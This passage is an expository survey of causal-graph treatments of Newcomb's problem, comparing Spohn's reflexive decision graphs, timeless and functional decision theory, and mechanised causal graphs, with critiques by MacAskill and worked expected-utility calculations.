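Spohn starts with a graph in which the act and the prediction each have an arrow to the payoff and nothing connects them. On this graph, taking both boxes is clearly better. If the graph also had an arrow from the act to the prediction, everyone would agree on taking one box, but that arrow seems to mean that the act changes the past. Spohn thinks backwards causation is absurd, but that the arrow still belongs in the graph. He uses Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle to explain why.

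A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. The payment depends only on a brain scanner's reading of your intention. By noon the scan will be over, so you will have no reason to drink. If you foresee this, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink the toxin.

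Spohn adds a node for what he calls the decision situation, meaning the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. If you make up your mind only at noon, this node influences the drinking but not the scanner, and you will leave the glass alone. If you make up your mind before midnight, it influences both:

decision situation → drinking → how you feel
decision situation → scanner reading → reward

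You should then decide to drink, because $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness. Spohn uses "decide" in a strong sense that includes refusing to reconsider, so you drink at noon.

Spohn calls a network of this kind a reflexive decision graph because it represents the agent's decision as one of the causes. Removing the decision node removes the common cause of the drinking and the earlier reading, which leaves their correlation unexplained. Spohn marks this correlation with a "shadow arrow" from the drinking to the reading.

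The reflexive graph for Newcomb's problem has the same shape:

decision situation → act → payoff
decision situation → prediction → box B → payoff

An agent who treats the decision situation as its choice takes one box, because deciding on one box leads the Predictor to fill it. The node stands for a physical state at a particular time, and its arrows are ordinary causal arrows, so Spohn counts his proposal as a form of causal decision theory.

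Eells had already drawn a graph with a separate decision node, but he placed an unknown common cause further back. One arrow runs from that cause to the prediction and another to the decision situation. An agent who knows its own decision situation learns nothing more about the common cause from its act, so it takes both boxes.

Spohn illustrates the difference with two fictions about smoking. In one, a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking is harmless. This matches Eells's graph, and Spohn sees no point in abstaining. In the other, the desire itself causes cancer, but not through smoking. This matches Spohn's graph, and he says a rational person would not have the desire and so would not smoke. In his view, the evidence that an agent's act gives about the world matters only when the agent's own intention is the common cause.

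To use this graph, the modeller must know that the agent was already committed to a choice before the Predictor made its prediction. One objection is that people in Newcomb's problem start deliberating only when they stand in front of the boxes. Spohn answers that by deliberating they may discover they were committed to one box all along, simply by being rational. In the same way, people already believe there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them.

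He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. The comparison doesn't help it much, because anyone who knows where polar bears live can answer at once, while people who have thought about Newcomb's problem for years still disagree about it. Someone who could still decide either way is not committed in a sense that rules out reconsidering, so the late-decision graph is the right one for that person, and it recommends taking both boxes.

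### The output of the agent's computation

Yudkowsky's construction lets the agent decide after the contents of box B are fixed. The agent, Andy, is an uploaded human, whose mind runs on a computer and can be copied exactly. Readers who doubt that this is possible for humans may imagine a species whose minds work this way. A recording tells Andy that the experimenters have already filled box B or left it empty, and asks him to choose. Before he does, the experimenters copy him and his surroundings, play the copy the same recording, and fill box B only if the copy takes one box.

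If the copying works, Andy and his simulation are as sure to agree as the two calculators. An observer could inspect Andy's state at 7 a.m. completely, without working out what he will do, and would still learn what Andy does from seeing what the simulation does. By the test for physical networks, the earlier state fails to screen off one act from the other. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the output of Andy's decision computation:

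output of the computation → simulated act → box B → payoff
output of the computation → Andy's act at 8 → payoff
Andy's state at 7 → simulated act
Andy's state at 7 → Andy's act at 8

The state at 7 corresponds to the calculator factory. It explains why both processes run the same computation, and the new node represents the output of that computation.

In TDT, Andy treats the node for his computation's output as his choice. The node isn't physical and doesn't occur at any particular time. It can influence every process that instantiates the computation, so changing it changes the simulated act, the contents of box B and Andy's own act together.

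Andy and an outside observer can use the same network. If either assigns a 60% probability to the output being "one box", they should also assign 60% to box B being full. Yudkowsky stresses that someone can accept the network as a source of probabilities without accepting TDT's rule for choosing.

The modeller must know which computation the agent runs and what else runs it. The network represents these physical facts through arrows into the act, not into the computation node. Yudkowsky shows this with his example of gum that protects the throat. To explain why carriers of the gene chew more gum, he imagines that people without the gene run a computation E, whose output is "avoid gum", while carriers run a computation X, whose output is "chew gum". A person's act then has arrows from the gene and from the outputs of E and X.

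The act depends only on E in people without the gene, and only on X in carriers. No arrow runs from the gene to either output, because a gene can affect which computation a brain carries out but not what that computation yields. Seeing someone chew gum is therefore evidence that they carry the gene, but imagining a different output for X does not change the probability that they carry it.

### How far Spohn's node and TDT's coincide

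Spohn's decision situation and Yudkowsky's computation node are each a common parent of the act and the prediction in their networks. An agent who sets either one to "one box" expects to find a million dollars. If the agent had made up its mind before the Predictor examined it, it should do the same thing whichever network it uses.

The two differ when the agent is still undecided at the time of the prediction. At 7 a.m., Andy has the beliefs and desires that will lead to his decision, but he hasn't decided yet. A causal arrow from a decision at 8 to a box filled at 7:30 would run backwards in time, which Spohn rules out.

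Letting the node stand for Andy's beliefs and desires at 7, before he has reached a conclusion, does not rescue the physical version. An observer could know these completely and still, like the person who inspected the calculators, be unsure of both acts but sure that they match. Spohn's node screens off the act from the prediction only if its value includes the conclusion, which nobody has worked out at 7.

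They also differ when nobody makes a prediction. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents who reason identically sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each would most like to defect while the other cooperates, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If they decide at the same moment, no ordinary causal arrow can run from one twin's decision situation to the other twin's act, but a computation node has arrows to both twins' acts.

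*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) uses the twins as its opening illustration. It presents functional decision theory, in which the node stands for a computation, as in TDT, and lists Spohn among those who had proposed related ideas.

### The output of a decision function

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had set out functional decision theory in a paper of 2017. In Levinstein and Soares's version, the agent's choice is a node labelled fdt(P, G), which stands for the output of the agent's decision algorithm on particular inputs. P is the agent's probabilities and G is its network. The agent's utilities and observations are inputs too, though the label leaves them out. The inputs thus include the network in which the node appears. For Newcomb's problem the arrows are:

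fdt(P, G) → act → payoff
fdt(P, G) → prediction → box B → payoff

As in TDT, the node is not physical. The FDT network is simpler because it has no node for the agent's earlier state and the prediction is a direct child of the function's output, whether or not the Predictor runs an exact copy.

Levinstein and Soares call the relation between the function's output and the prediction subjunctive dependence. The prediction depends on the output in this sense if it would have been different had the function produced a different output. This dependence need not follow the order of events, so it can hold even if the Predictor made its prediction before the agent was born.

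An accurate record of predictions is not enough to justify an arrow from the agent's decision function to the prediction. The modeller also has to know how the Predictor makes the prediction. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and that the Predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed agent who knows this should leave the arrow out, and on FDT it should take both boxes. The correlation between act and prediction is as strong as in the original story, but the prediction would be the same even if the agent's reasoning came out differently.

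Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that imagining a different output for a fixed function requires a counterpossible, and that there is no full theory of counterpossibles. They also acknowledge that there is no full theory of how similar two algorithms must be before the output of one can stand in for the output of the other. They hold that the right arrows are still clear in the cases they discuss. That seems fair in the eye-colour case, but it is less obvious for a Predictor who uses a rough approximation of the agent.

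### Giving every variable a node for its rule

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) places several of these choices in one network. In a mechanised causal graph, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism. The mechanism's value determines how likely each value of the variable is, given its ordinary parents. For example, the mechanism for wetness could set a 99% probability that rain or the sprinkler wets the pavement. Setting the pavement to "wet" changes only what happens on one occasion, so changing how wetness responds to rain requires setting the mechanism.

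The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, which states what it would do given each thing it might observe. In Newcomb's problem there is nothing to observe before choosing, so the rule amounts to "take one box" or "take both". The graph is:

decision rule → decision → payoff
decision rule → rule for the prediction → prediction → payoff

The decision rule, rather than the agent's predisposition, now explains why the prediction matches the act. The payoff also has a mechanism, which MacDermott and colleagues omit because it makes no difference here.

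EDT, CDT and FDT can all use this graph, but they evaluate a decision differently. EDT conditions on the decision, which gives information about the decision rule, then about the rule for the prediction, and so about the prediction and the payoff. CDT sets the decision, which cuts the arrow from the decision rule to the decision and leaves the prediction unchanged. FDT sets the decision rule, which affects the payoff through both the decision and the prediction.

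Separating the rule from the decision also avoids a cycle when the agent sees the prediction first. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see whether box B is full, so an arrow runs from the prediction to the decision. If the Predictor responded to the decision, another arrow would run from the decision to the prediction, creating a cycle. The problem could also be contradictory, because an agent could follow the rule "take one box only if box B is empty" and make every prediction false. MacDermott and colleagues instead have the Predictor respond to the decision rule, filling box B if the rule says to take one box when box B is full.

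Whether the decision rule is physical depends on what the modeller means by changing it. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with twins who run the same source code. Changing a twin's rule could mean altering the result of compiling the code on that twin's machine, which leaves the other twin's rule unchanged. The source code is then a common cause of the two rules in the graph. Changing the rule could also mean changing how the code compiles wherever it runs, in which case an arrow goes from one twin's rule to the other's. They call this second kind of graph logical-causal, and FDT uses it.

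The two readings require different knowledge. In principle, a randomised trial could supply the physical graph. Researchers would randomly assign acts or decision rules to agents similar to the one deciding, and record how they fared. The assignment would have to come from outside the system, so that no predictor could have foreseen it. EDT needs only observations of similar agents making their own decisions. For the logical-causal graph, MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how to learn the effects of an intervention from observation and experiment. This is a more serious problem than not knowing which computation a machine runs, because it would remain even if the modeller had every machine's code.

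### Six decision theories on two axes

MacDermott and colleagues use these graphs to classify decision theories by two questions. One is how the agent calculates expected utility: by conditioning (evidential), by intervening in a physical causal graph (causal), or by intervening in a logical-causal graph (functional). The other is whether the agent is updateful, which means that it chooses a decision and takes its observations as given, or updateless, which means that it chooses a whole decision rule without conditioning on what it has seen. The answers combine to give six theories:

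| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT (updateful) | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT (updateful) | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT (updateless) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

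The row for updateless CDT shows the effect of choosing a rule instead of a decision. This theory considers only physical causes, but it recommends taking one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem because the agent's rule causes the Predictor's. Its recommendation differs from FDT's only in the twins case, where neither rule causes the other. An agent therefore doesn't need a computation node to take one box in Newcomb's problem as this graph depicts it. The argument for such a node has to come from cases like the twins' or Andy's, where a physical network leaves a correlation unexplained.

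The classification simplifies the original FDT. MacDermott and colleagues note that Yudkowsky and Soares's agent chooses what its rule outputs on the current observation, while theirs chooses the entire rule. The classification also drops Scott Garrabrant's distinction between agents who see themselves as controlling a physical event and those who see themselves as controlling an algorithm's output. Combined with his other two distinctions, this one gives eight positions. MacDermott and colleagues think this distinction makes no difference to an evidential theorist, because evidence about what you decide is also evidence about what agents like you decide.

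For the same reason, they suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It needs only observed correlations, and they think it differs from FDT only on problems that may not be well defined.

They know of no earlier version of updateful FDT, though they say it is somewhat similar to Spohn's proposal. To get the graph for updateful FDT, they suggest reversing the arrow between the decision rule and the decision, so that choosing the decision affects the rule. The reversed arrow does resemble Spohn's shadow arrow, which also runs from the act to something earlier. But Spohn treats the shadow arrow as shorthand for a graph whose arrows are all physically causal, and in that graph the agent chooses at the common cause of the act and the prediction. An updateless CDT agent also chooses there in Newcomb's problem.

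The table below compares the six constructions by which node the agent treats as its choice. For mechanised graphs, it lists the decision rule, which updateless theories use.

| Construction | What the node stands for | Physical? | What it can influence in Newcomb's problem | What the modeller must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act node | The bodily act | Yes | The payoff | What the Predictor examined, and that the act cannot affect box B |
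| Pearl's added variable | A decision to set the act or leave it alone | Yes | The act and the payoff | That the decision's causes have no other link to the outcome |
| Spohn's reflexive graph | Beliefs and desires ending in an intention | Yes | The act, the prediction, box B and the payoff | That the agent was decided before the prediction |
| TDT | The output of the agent's decision computation | No | The act, the simulated act, box B and the payoff | Which processes run the same computation |
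| FDT | The output of the decision function on given inputs | No | The act, the prediction, box B and the payoff | How the prediction depends on the function |
| Mechanised graph | The agent's decision rule | Depends on what changing the rule means | The act, the rule for the prediction, the prediction and the payoff | Which rules depend on which, and whether a change affects one machine or all |

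## Linking a computation to copies, predictors and faulty machines

The two distant calculators were reliable machines of the same design, and the Predictor ran an exact copy of Andy, so it was clear how to connect each to a computation node. Most machines are less reliable, and most predictors would have to take shortcuts or guess.

### Exact copies and short cuts

An exact copy is the easiest case. Andy's act and the simulated act each take the value of their shared node with probability 1, or very slightly less to allow for errors such as one caused by a cosmic ray.

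A machine can also follow different steps and still be certain to give the same answer. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the story of the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, whose teacher punished him by making him add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. In the usual telling, Gauss saw that they form 50 pairs, each adding up to 101 (1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on), and answered 5050 at once.

Suppose one machine adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time while another multiplies 50 by 101. An observer who knows Gauss's argument but hasn't done the multiplication doesn't know what either machine will display, but she is sure the displays will match. Yudkowsky's rule is that if A implies B, and not-A implies not-B, then A and B have the same probability and can share a node. The sum and the product therefore need only one node.

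The same is true of a Predictor that skips steps in Andy's reasoning that provably never affect his conclusion. Its program finishes before Andy does, but its answer and his are still children of the same node. An observer who had not seen the proof would need two nodes, and the dependence between two mathematical facts raises further difficulties.

### A predictor that is right 999 times in 1,000

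Usually nobody can prove that a prediction will match the choice. Suppose Andy will choose in a room with green walls, and the Predictor simulates a million Andys in rooms of every other colour. If 999 out of every 1,000 take only box B, the Predictor can be 99.9% confident that the real Andy will do the same, because the wall colour gives him no reason to take one box or two, provided he does not know that green marks the real room. If Andy were so undecided that small details could sway him, the simulations might split 70 to 30, and the Predictor would be much less confident.

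Yudkowsky thinks people hold firm enough opinions about Newcomb's problem to be fairly predictable. If he heard that someone could predict a person's choice with 90% accuracy after talking to them for an hour, he would be sceptical but open to persuasion.

Mathematicians already use procedures that track a mathematical fact with a known error rate. The Rabin–Miller test checks whether a number is prime by running repeated trials with randomly chosen bases. A composite number passes each trial with probability at most 1/4, so its chance of passing ten trials is less than one in a million.

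For a fallible Predictor, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and attaches an error rate to it:

output of the computation → prediction → box B → payoff

p(prediction is "one box" | output is "one box") = 0.999
p(prediction is "one box" | output is "both boxes") = 0.001

If an observer thinks there is a 60% probability that Andy's output is "one box", she should assign a probability of 0.6 × 0.999 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.5998 to box B being full. If she looks inside and finds the million dollars, her probability that his output is "one box" rises to 0.5994/0.5998, or just over 99.9%.

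Yudkowsky points the arrow towards the prediction because changing how Andy reasons would change the simulation, but tampering with the simulation would not change Andy's choice. He makes the prediction an ordinary physical node because whether the Predictor's approximation has gone wrong is a discoverable fact about the world. The Predictor's own computation would need a node only if it ran in more than one place that mattered to the problem.

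He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and attributes this to the kind of network he is using, which suits causal chains better than proofs. In a causal chain from A to B to C to D, someone who knows A can still learn more about D by observing C. If each link is instead a logical implication, someone who knows A and can follow the proof can deduce D without observing C.

Yudkowsky would abandon the arrow if it led anyone to give a high probability to something they could tell was improbable. He mostly uses examples with perfect copies, and believes a very small chance of error would not change TDT's advice in any of them.

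### Two calculators show 17 and one shows 18

An error rate also lets an observer combine evidence from machines that disagree. Suppose three calculators work on the same sum. Each is right with probability 0.9, and their faults are independent. The observer knows only that the answer is 17 or 18, with equal probability. Two calculators show 17 and one shows 18.

The correct answer is a computation node with an arrow to each display. If the answer is 17, two machines are right and one is wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. If it is 18, two are wrong and one is right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. Therefore:

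p(answer is 17 | displays) = (0.5 × 0.081) / (0.5 × 0.081 + 0.5 × 0.009) = 0.9

The 18 cancels one of the 17s, so the observer is as confident in 17 as she would be after seeing it on a single machine. She should expect a fourth calculator to show 17 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is lower than 0.9 because that calculator could also be wrong.

The calculation fails if the faults have a common cause. Suppose the two machines that show 17 contain the same unreliable chip, so they are always right together or wrong together. Together they then provide only as much evidence as the one machine that shows 18, and the probability of 17 falls back to 50%. The modeller can repair the network by adding a node for the chip, which is an ordinary physical cause.

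### Not knowing which computation a machine runs

A wrong display may also come from a machine that is working perfectly on a different problem, perhaps because someone typed in the wrong number. A modeller can represent this possibility with a gating variable, an extra parent of the display whose value determines which computation the display follows. If A and B are the outputs of two computations, the rule is:

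p(display | A, B, gate) = p(display | A) if the gate is set to A
p(display | A, B, gate) = p(display | B) if the gate is set to B

The gate stands for a physical fact, such as the position of a switch or the contents of a memory chip. Pearl's added variable F works similarly, since it determines whether a variable follows its usual causes or an instruction. Once the observer knows the gate is set to A, the output of B is irrelevant to the display. Yudkowsky uses the established term "context-specific independence" for this pattern. The gene in the gum example is also a gate, because it determines which of two computations a person's brain carries out.

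A gate supports inferences that a plain error rate does not. Suppose the three calculators never make mistakes, but each has a 10% chance of working on sum B instead of sum A. Each sum comes to 17 or 18, and all four combinations are equally likely. Displays of 17, 17 and 18 can occur only if the sums have different answers:

| Answers | Probability of the displays 17, 17 and 18 |
|---|---|
| A is 17 and B is 18 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 |
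| A is 18 and B is 17 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
| A and B are the same | 0 |

The probability that A is 17 is again 0.9, but now the observer should also be 90% confident that B is 18. If the odd display were just a fault, she could not infer anything from it about any other sum.

The same device can describe a Predictor. Suppose it runs the agent's computation with probability r and otherwise guesses by tossing a fair coin. It is certain to be right when it runs the computation, and right half the time when it guesses:

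p(correct) = r × 1 + (1 − r) × 1/2 = (1 + r)/2

The Predictor does no better than chance when r = 0, is right 75% of the time when r = 0.5, and is right 99.9% of the time when r = 0.998. If nothing else in the network depends on the gate, the modeller can leave the gate out and give the arrow from the agent's computation an error rate of (1 − r)/2.

### Accurate predictors that run something else

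This formula assumes that a Predictor can only guess if it doesn't run the agent's computation. But it may have other evidence, as the philosopher William MacAskill points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). For example, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, the Predictor could base its prediction only on where the player is from. It might also know how the player has acted before, or paint a box the player's favourite colour, expecting the player to take it.

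If 90% of Scots take one box and 90% of the English take both, a Predictor that goes by nationality is right 90% of the time. So is a Predictor that runs the agent's computation with r = 0.8. Their records look the same, but the network has no arrow from the agent's output to the first Predictor, just as it has none to the Predictor that looked only at eye colour.

MacAskill thinks most possible predictors are more like the one that bases its prediction on nationality, so FDT would take both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. In his view, this removes much of the theory's appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the Predictor worked. Several commenters on his essay agree that FDT takes both boxes here but say that it is right to, since an English player cannot get the million from a Predictor that pays only Scots.

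Abram Demski, who also commented on a draft, suggests there could be a weak link even in this case. Perhaps 10% of Scots take both boxes for the same reason as the player, such as a fairy tale they read as children. If the player's reasoning led to a different choice, theirs would too, and the national statistics would shift. The shift might still be too small to change the prediction.

Another difficulty is that Predictors with the same error rate can make their predictions in different ways. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a critical blog post, imagines a gene that matches people's choices 99.9% of the time. One Predictor tests players for the gene. Another simulates them, also with 99.9% accuracy, and is wrong about exactly the same people. The two always make the same prediction, but according to the post, FDT takes both boxes when the Predictor tests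 for the gene and only one when it simulates the player. The post finds this implausible. It argues that if both Predictors sent a signal and the first to arrive determined what went into the box, it surely wouldn't matter which arrived first.

A commenter on the post replies that FDT takes both boxes whether the predictor uses the gene or the simulation, because a simulation that errs exactly when the gene doesn't match the choice tracks the gene and does not respond to the agent's reasoning. This is a good answer if the simulation would still match the gene however the agent reasoned. But if the two methods have only happened to agree about every player so far, FDT treats them differently, and its defenders have to reject the principle that only the predictions matter.

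The post also raises the question of what the number on the arrow measures when the other party is similar but not identical to the agent, such as a brother or an almost exact copy. If it measures how likely the brother is to cooperate given that the agent does, FDT becomes an updateless form of EDT. If it measures how the brother's algorithm would change if the agent's had a different output, there is probably no fact for it to measure, according to the post. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a defence of the theory, concedes that FDT may be underdefined but argues that well-defined variants can achieve FDT's aims.

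MacAskill has a related worry about a physical process that influences both the agent's choice and the contents of the box, and that is made a little more like a predictor at each step. At some point FDT must switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change should make this difference.

Defenders answer that any theory that picks the best option has thresholds. If the price of one hotel rises by a cent at a time, a traveller will eventually switch to another. With a gating variable, r can likewise rise smoothly until one option overtakes the other. But r is the probability that the Predictor runs the agent's computation, so this answer assumes there is a fact about whether it does.

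### Calculators with opposite signs

MacAskill denies that there is such a fact. He compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign land that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. For 2 + 2, our calculator shows 4 and the foreign one shows −4.

If the minus sign means the same abroad as it does here, the foreign machine works out the sum and then negates the answer, so the two machines run different algorithms. If foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, the machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. Nothing inside either machine determines which description is correct.

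MacAskill concludes that the algorithm a process runs depends on how someone interprets its inputs and outputs. The choice of interpretation is arbitrary, so he thinks FDT's advice is arbitrary too. Even if the Predictor simulates the agent, whether FDT recommends taking one box or both depends on how someone interprets the simulation's symbols.

One commenter replies that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that each state of one corresponds to a state of the other, and that this is all FDT requires. If the simulated agent answers in French, the real agent can compare the outcome when it says "one box" and the simulation says "une boîte" with the outcome when they say "two boxes" and "deux boîtes". The two agents may differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but none of these affects what goes into box B.

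A causal network supports this reply. The modeller can draw arrows from one node, the sum, to both displays, and give the foreign display a rule that reverses the sign. The probabilities the network assigns to the marks on the two screens then don't depend on what the foreign minus sign means. By the rule for Gauss's sum, a number and its negative can share a node because each determines the other. In Newcomb's problem, the mechanism that fills the box also limits how we can interpret the simulation. If "une boîte" makes the machine deposit a million dollars, the machine will deposit the money even if we interpret the phrase as "two boxes".

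Another commenter on *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* proposes a test that does not mention interpretation. Two machines count as running the same computation if knowing the output of one helps you work out the output of the other. The commenter admits that this works only for programs hard enough to run that you would notice a shortcut. It is useless for 2 + 2, because everyone already knows what both machines will display. But an agent needs the test only to find other instances of itself, and it does not know its own output while it is still deciding.

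The commenter applies this to a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins in different rooms. One twin is in a red room and runs on a program written in C. The other is in a blue room, and its program is written in a language identical to C except that capital and small letters have swapped roles. The first twin supposes that its program outputs "cooperate". Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout the steps that produced this output leaves them valid, so the same program would cooperate in a blue room if its twin were in a red one. Translating the program into the other language doesn't change what it does, so the other twin also cooperates. By the same argument, if one defects, both do, so the first twin should cooperate.

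The argument works only if every step can be translated exactly, so it applies to differences in notation but not to the brother who only resembles the agent.

Demski admits that the lack of a theory here is a serious problem for FDT. He suggests that dependence between computations could be subjective, like a Bayesian's prior probabilities, although he grants that more indeterminacy is worse than less. He also thinks that other questions require facts about what a physical system computes. For example, if whether an animal is suffering depends on what its brain computes, then someone who denies that such facts exist must give up more than FDT.

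### Rocks, walls and word processors

MacAskill's calculators allow two reasonable interpretations. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object allows far more, because it carries out every finite automaton without inputs or outputs. A finite automaton is an abstract machine that moves by fixed rules among a limited number of states.

Suppose a machine passes through the states A, B, A, B, A, B, A in seven minutes. Putnam assumes that a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, since outside influences keep changing it slightly. If we label the rock's states A during the odd minutes and B during the even minutes, it also goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A in those seven minutes. Under a different labelling, it would carry out a different program. For machines with inputs and outputs, Putnam argues that anything with the right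 outward behaviour carries out every program that would produce that behaviour.

John Searle made a similar claim in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall had the same structure as the program. He concluded that physics does not determine what an object computes, and that an observer has to assign a computation to it.

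David Chalmers gave the best-known reply in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). A program specifies what would happen from any of its states, including those it never enters on a particular run. Putnam's labels describe only what the rock did during those seven minutes. If the rock had started differently, the labels would not determine which of its states counted as A or B, and nothing would ensure that it followed the program's rules.

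Chalmers found that this requirement was not enough, because an object containing a reliable clock and a dial that records its starting state can meet it for any automaton without inputs. He therefore also required that the parts of a computation's state correspond to separate parts of the object, and that these parts affect one another as the program specifies. A word processor has a great many parts that interact in particular ways, and a wall almost certainly has no set of parts that interact in the same ways.

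Gualtiero Piccinini instead gives a mechanistic account, on which an object computes only if it has the function of processing a physical medium, such as voltages, according to a rule. Calculators have this function because people build them for it, while rocks lack it.

These replies rule out most of the unwanted interpretations, but they still allow both of MacAskill's. His foreign calculator meets Chalmers's conditions whether we read its minus sign as marking negative numbers or positive ones, and Chalmers accepts that one object can carry out several computations at once. MacAskill observes that almost every account of computation has this consequence. He fears that if some process in the US economy were isomorphic to the agent's algorithm, an FDT agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice. Demski agrees that a satisfactory theory must avoid this, and calls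 the problem one of the main obstacles to finding such a theory.

The test for physical networks distinguishes these cases. An observer who has fully inspected two calculators can still learn what one will display by looking at the other. With Putnam's rock, she must know both the rock's history and the program's run before she can assign the labels, so learning the program's output cannot help her predict the rock. The rock therefore needs no arrow from the computation. An economic process needs one only if a well-informed observer would learn something new about it from the agent's choice, and in that case the agent has a reason to take the economy into account.

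This standard depends on what the observer has worked out. Someone who had already calculated both displays would learn nothing from either, and two people who knew different proofs might draw different arrows. Demski can accept this, since he allows the dependence to be subjective. The standard still doesn't meet MacAskill's demand for an objective fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm.

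## Intervening on the decision and working out expected utility

Once a network has its arrows and error rates, an agent can use it to compare options. The agent picks the node that represents its decision and sets it to one of the options. It then follows the arrows out of that node, recalculates the probability of everything they lead to, and leaves the rest of the network alone. This gives a probability for each outcome x, and from these the agent calculates the option's expected utility. After doing the same for every option, it chooses the one with the highest result:

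EU(a) = Σₓ u(x) × p(x | do(decision node = a))

CDT applies this formula to the act node, while TDT and FDT apply it to a computation node. EDT also uses the act node, but conditions on it instead of setting it. These methods can disagree only when something other than the act, such as a gene or a prediction, produces some of the correlation between the act and the outcome.

An agent can set the node to "both boxes" without expecting to take both boxes. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the altered network to notes on scratch paper, which an agent uses for a calculation and then throws away.

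### Newcomb's problem at 99% accuracy

Suppose the Predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice it is predicting, and count each dollar as one unit of utility. A TDT agent first sets the output of its computation to "one box". Its act follows, and the prediction matches with probability 0.99, so box B has a 99% chance of being full. If the agent sets the output to "both boxes" instead, that chance falls to 1%:

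EU(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
EU(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT reaches the same figures by conditioning on the act, since 99% of those who take one box find it full. (*Functional Decision Theory* prints $999,000 for EDT's first figure, apparently by mistake, because the paper's own probabilities give $990,000.)

A CDT agent sets the act, which has no arrow to box B. If p is its probability that the box is full, p stays the same for both options:

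EU(one box) = p × $1,000,000
EU(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is. At p = 0.5, for example, the agent compares $500,000 with $501,000.

The three calculations differ only in how much the choice changes the chance of a full box. Write f₁ for that chance when the agent considers one box and f₂ for when it considers both. Then:

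EU(one box) − EU(both boxes) = $1,000,000 × (f₁ − f₂) − $1,000

Taking one box has the higher expected utility if f₁ exceeds f₂ by more than 0.001. In CDT's calculation, f₁ and f₂ are equal. If the Predictor's accuracy is q for both choices, TDT and EDT use f₁ = q and f₂ = 1 − q, so taking one box is better when 2q − 1 > 0.001, or when q is above 50.05%.

A Predictor needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss to pass this threshold. If it runs the agent's computation with probability r and otherwise tosses a fair coin, r only has to be greater than 0.001. The threshold is low because box A holds so little compared with box B. If box A held $500,000, the Predictor would need to be more than 75% accurate.

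The Predictor's accuracy affects a TDT agent's choice only if the Predictor is accurate because its prediction depends on the agent's computation. If it bases its prediction on the agent's nationality, f₁ = f₂ however often it is right, so a TDT agent takes both boxes.

### What each agent believes about box B

The value of p does not affect which boxes a CDT agent takes, but it can affect other choices. Yudkowsky imagines a third button that takes both boxes and also places a $100 bet, which pays $500 if box B is full. Suppose the Predictor has filled the box in 63 of its last 100 games. A CDT agent that therefore sets p to 0.63 expects the bet to gain 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215, so it presses the third button. The Predictor has foreseen that the agent will take both boxes and has left box B empty, so the agent gets $900 instead of $1,000.

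The agent could have avoided this by first working out that it would take both boxes. Its p would then have fallen to about 0.01, and the bet would have had an expected loss of $95. A causal theorist can accept this as good advice about forming beliefs, but it does not change the comparison between taking one box and taking both, because the $1,000 advantage of taking both is the same at any p.

An agent that has followed FDT's reasoning is nearly sure that it will take one box, so it is about 99% sure that box B is full. This confidence gives it no reason to switch to both boxes for the extra $1,000. To evaluate switching, the agent has to set its function's output to "both boxes", which changes the prediction as well as the act. In that calculation, the chance that box B is full is 1%, however confident the agent was beforehand.

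Yudkowsky and Soares use the same point against the dominance argument for taking both boxes. That argument compares the two acts while holding the prediction fixed, which they liken to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. If we instead hold fixed the close match between the prediction and the function's output, switching to two boxes makes the agent poorer. Each way of imagining alternatives has its own version of dominance, so they conclude that dominance can't be a neutral test between theories. They prefer to compare how much agents earn, but a causal theorist who thinks the Predictor pays people to be irrational will not accept that test as neutral either.

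### Setting a node that has no parents

TDT and EDT gave the same answer to Newcomb's problem even though one sets a node and the other conditions on it. For the computation node itself, it makes no difference which of these the agent does. Let O be the node for the output, and let v stand for all the other variables. The network's probability for any complete state of affairs is:

p(o, v) = p(o) × (the factors for the other variables)

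Setting O to o strikes out the factor p(o). Conditioning on O = o keeps that factor and then divides everything by the total probability that O = o. Since O has no parents, this total is p(o), so the two cancel:

p(v | O = o) = p(o) × (the other factors) / p(o) = p(v | do(O = o))

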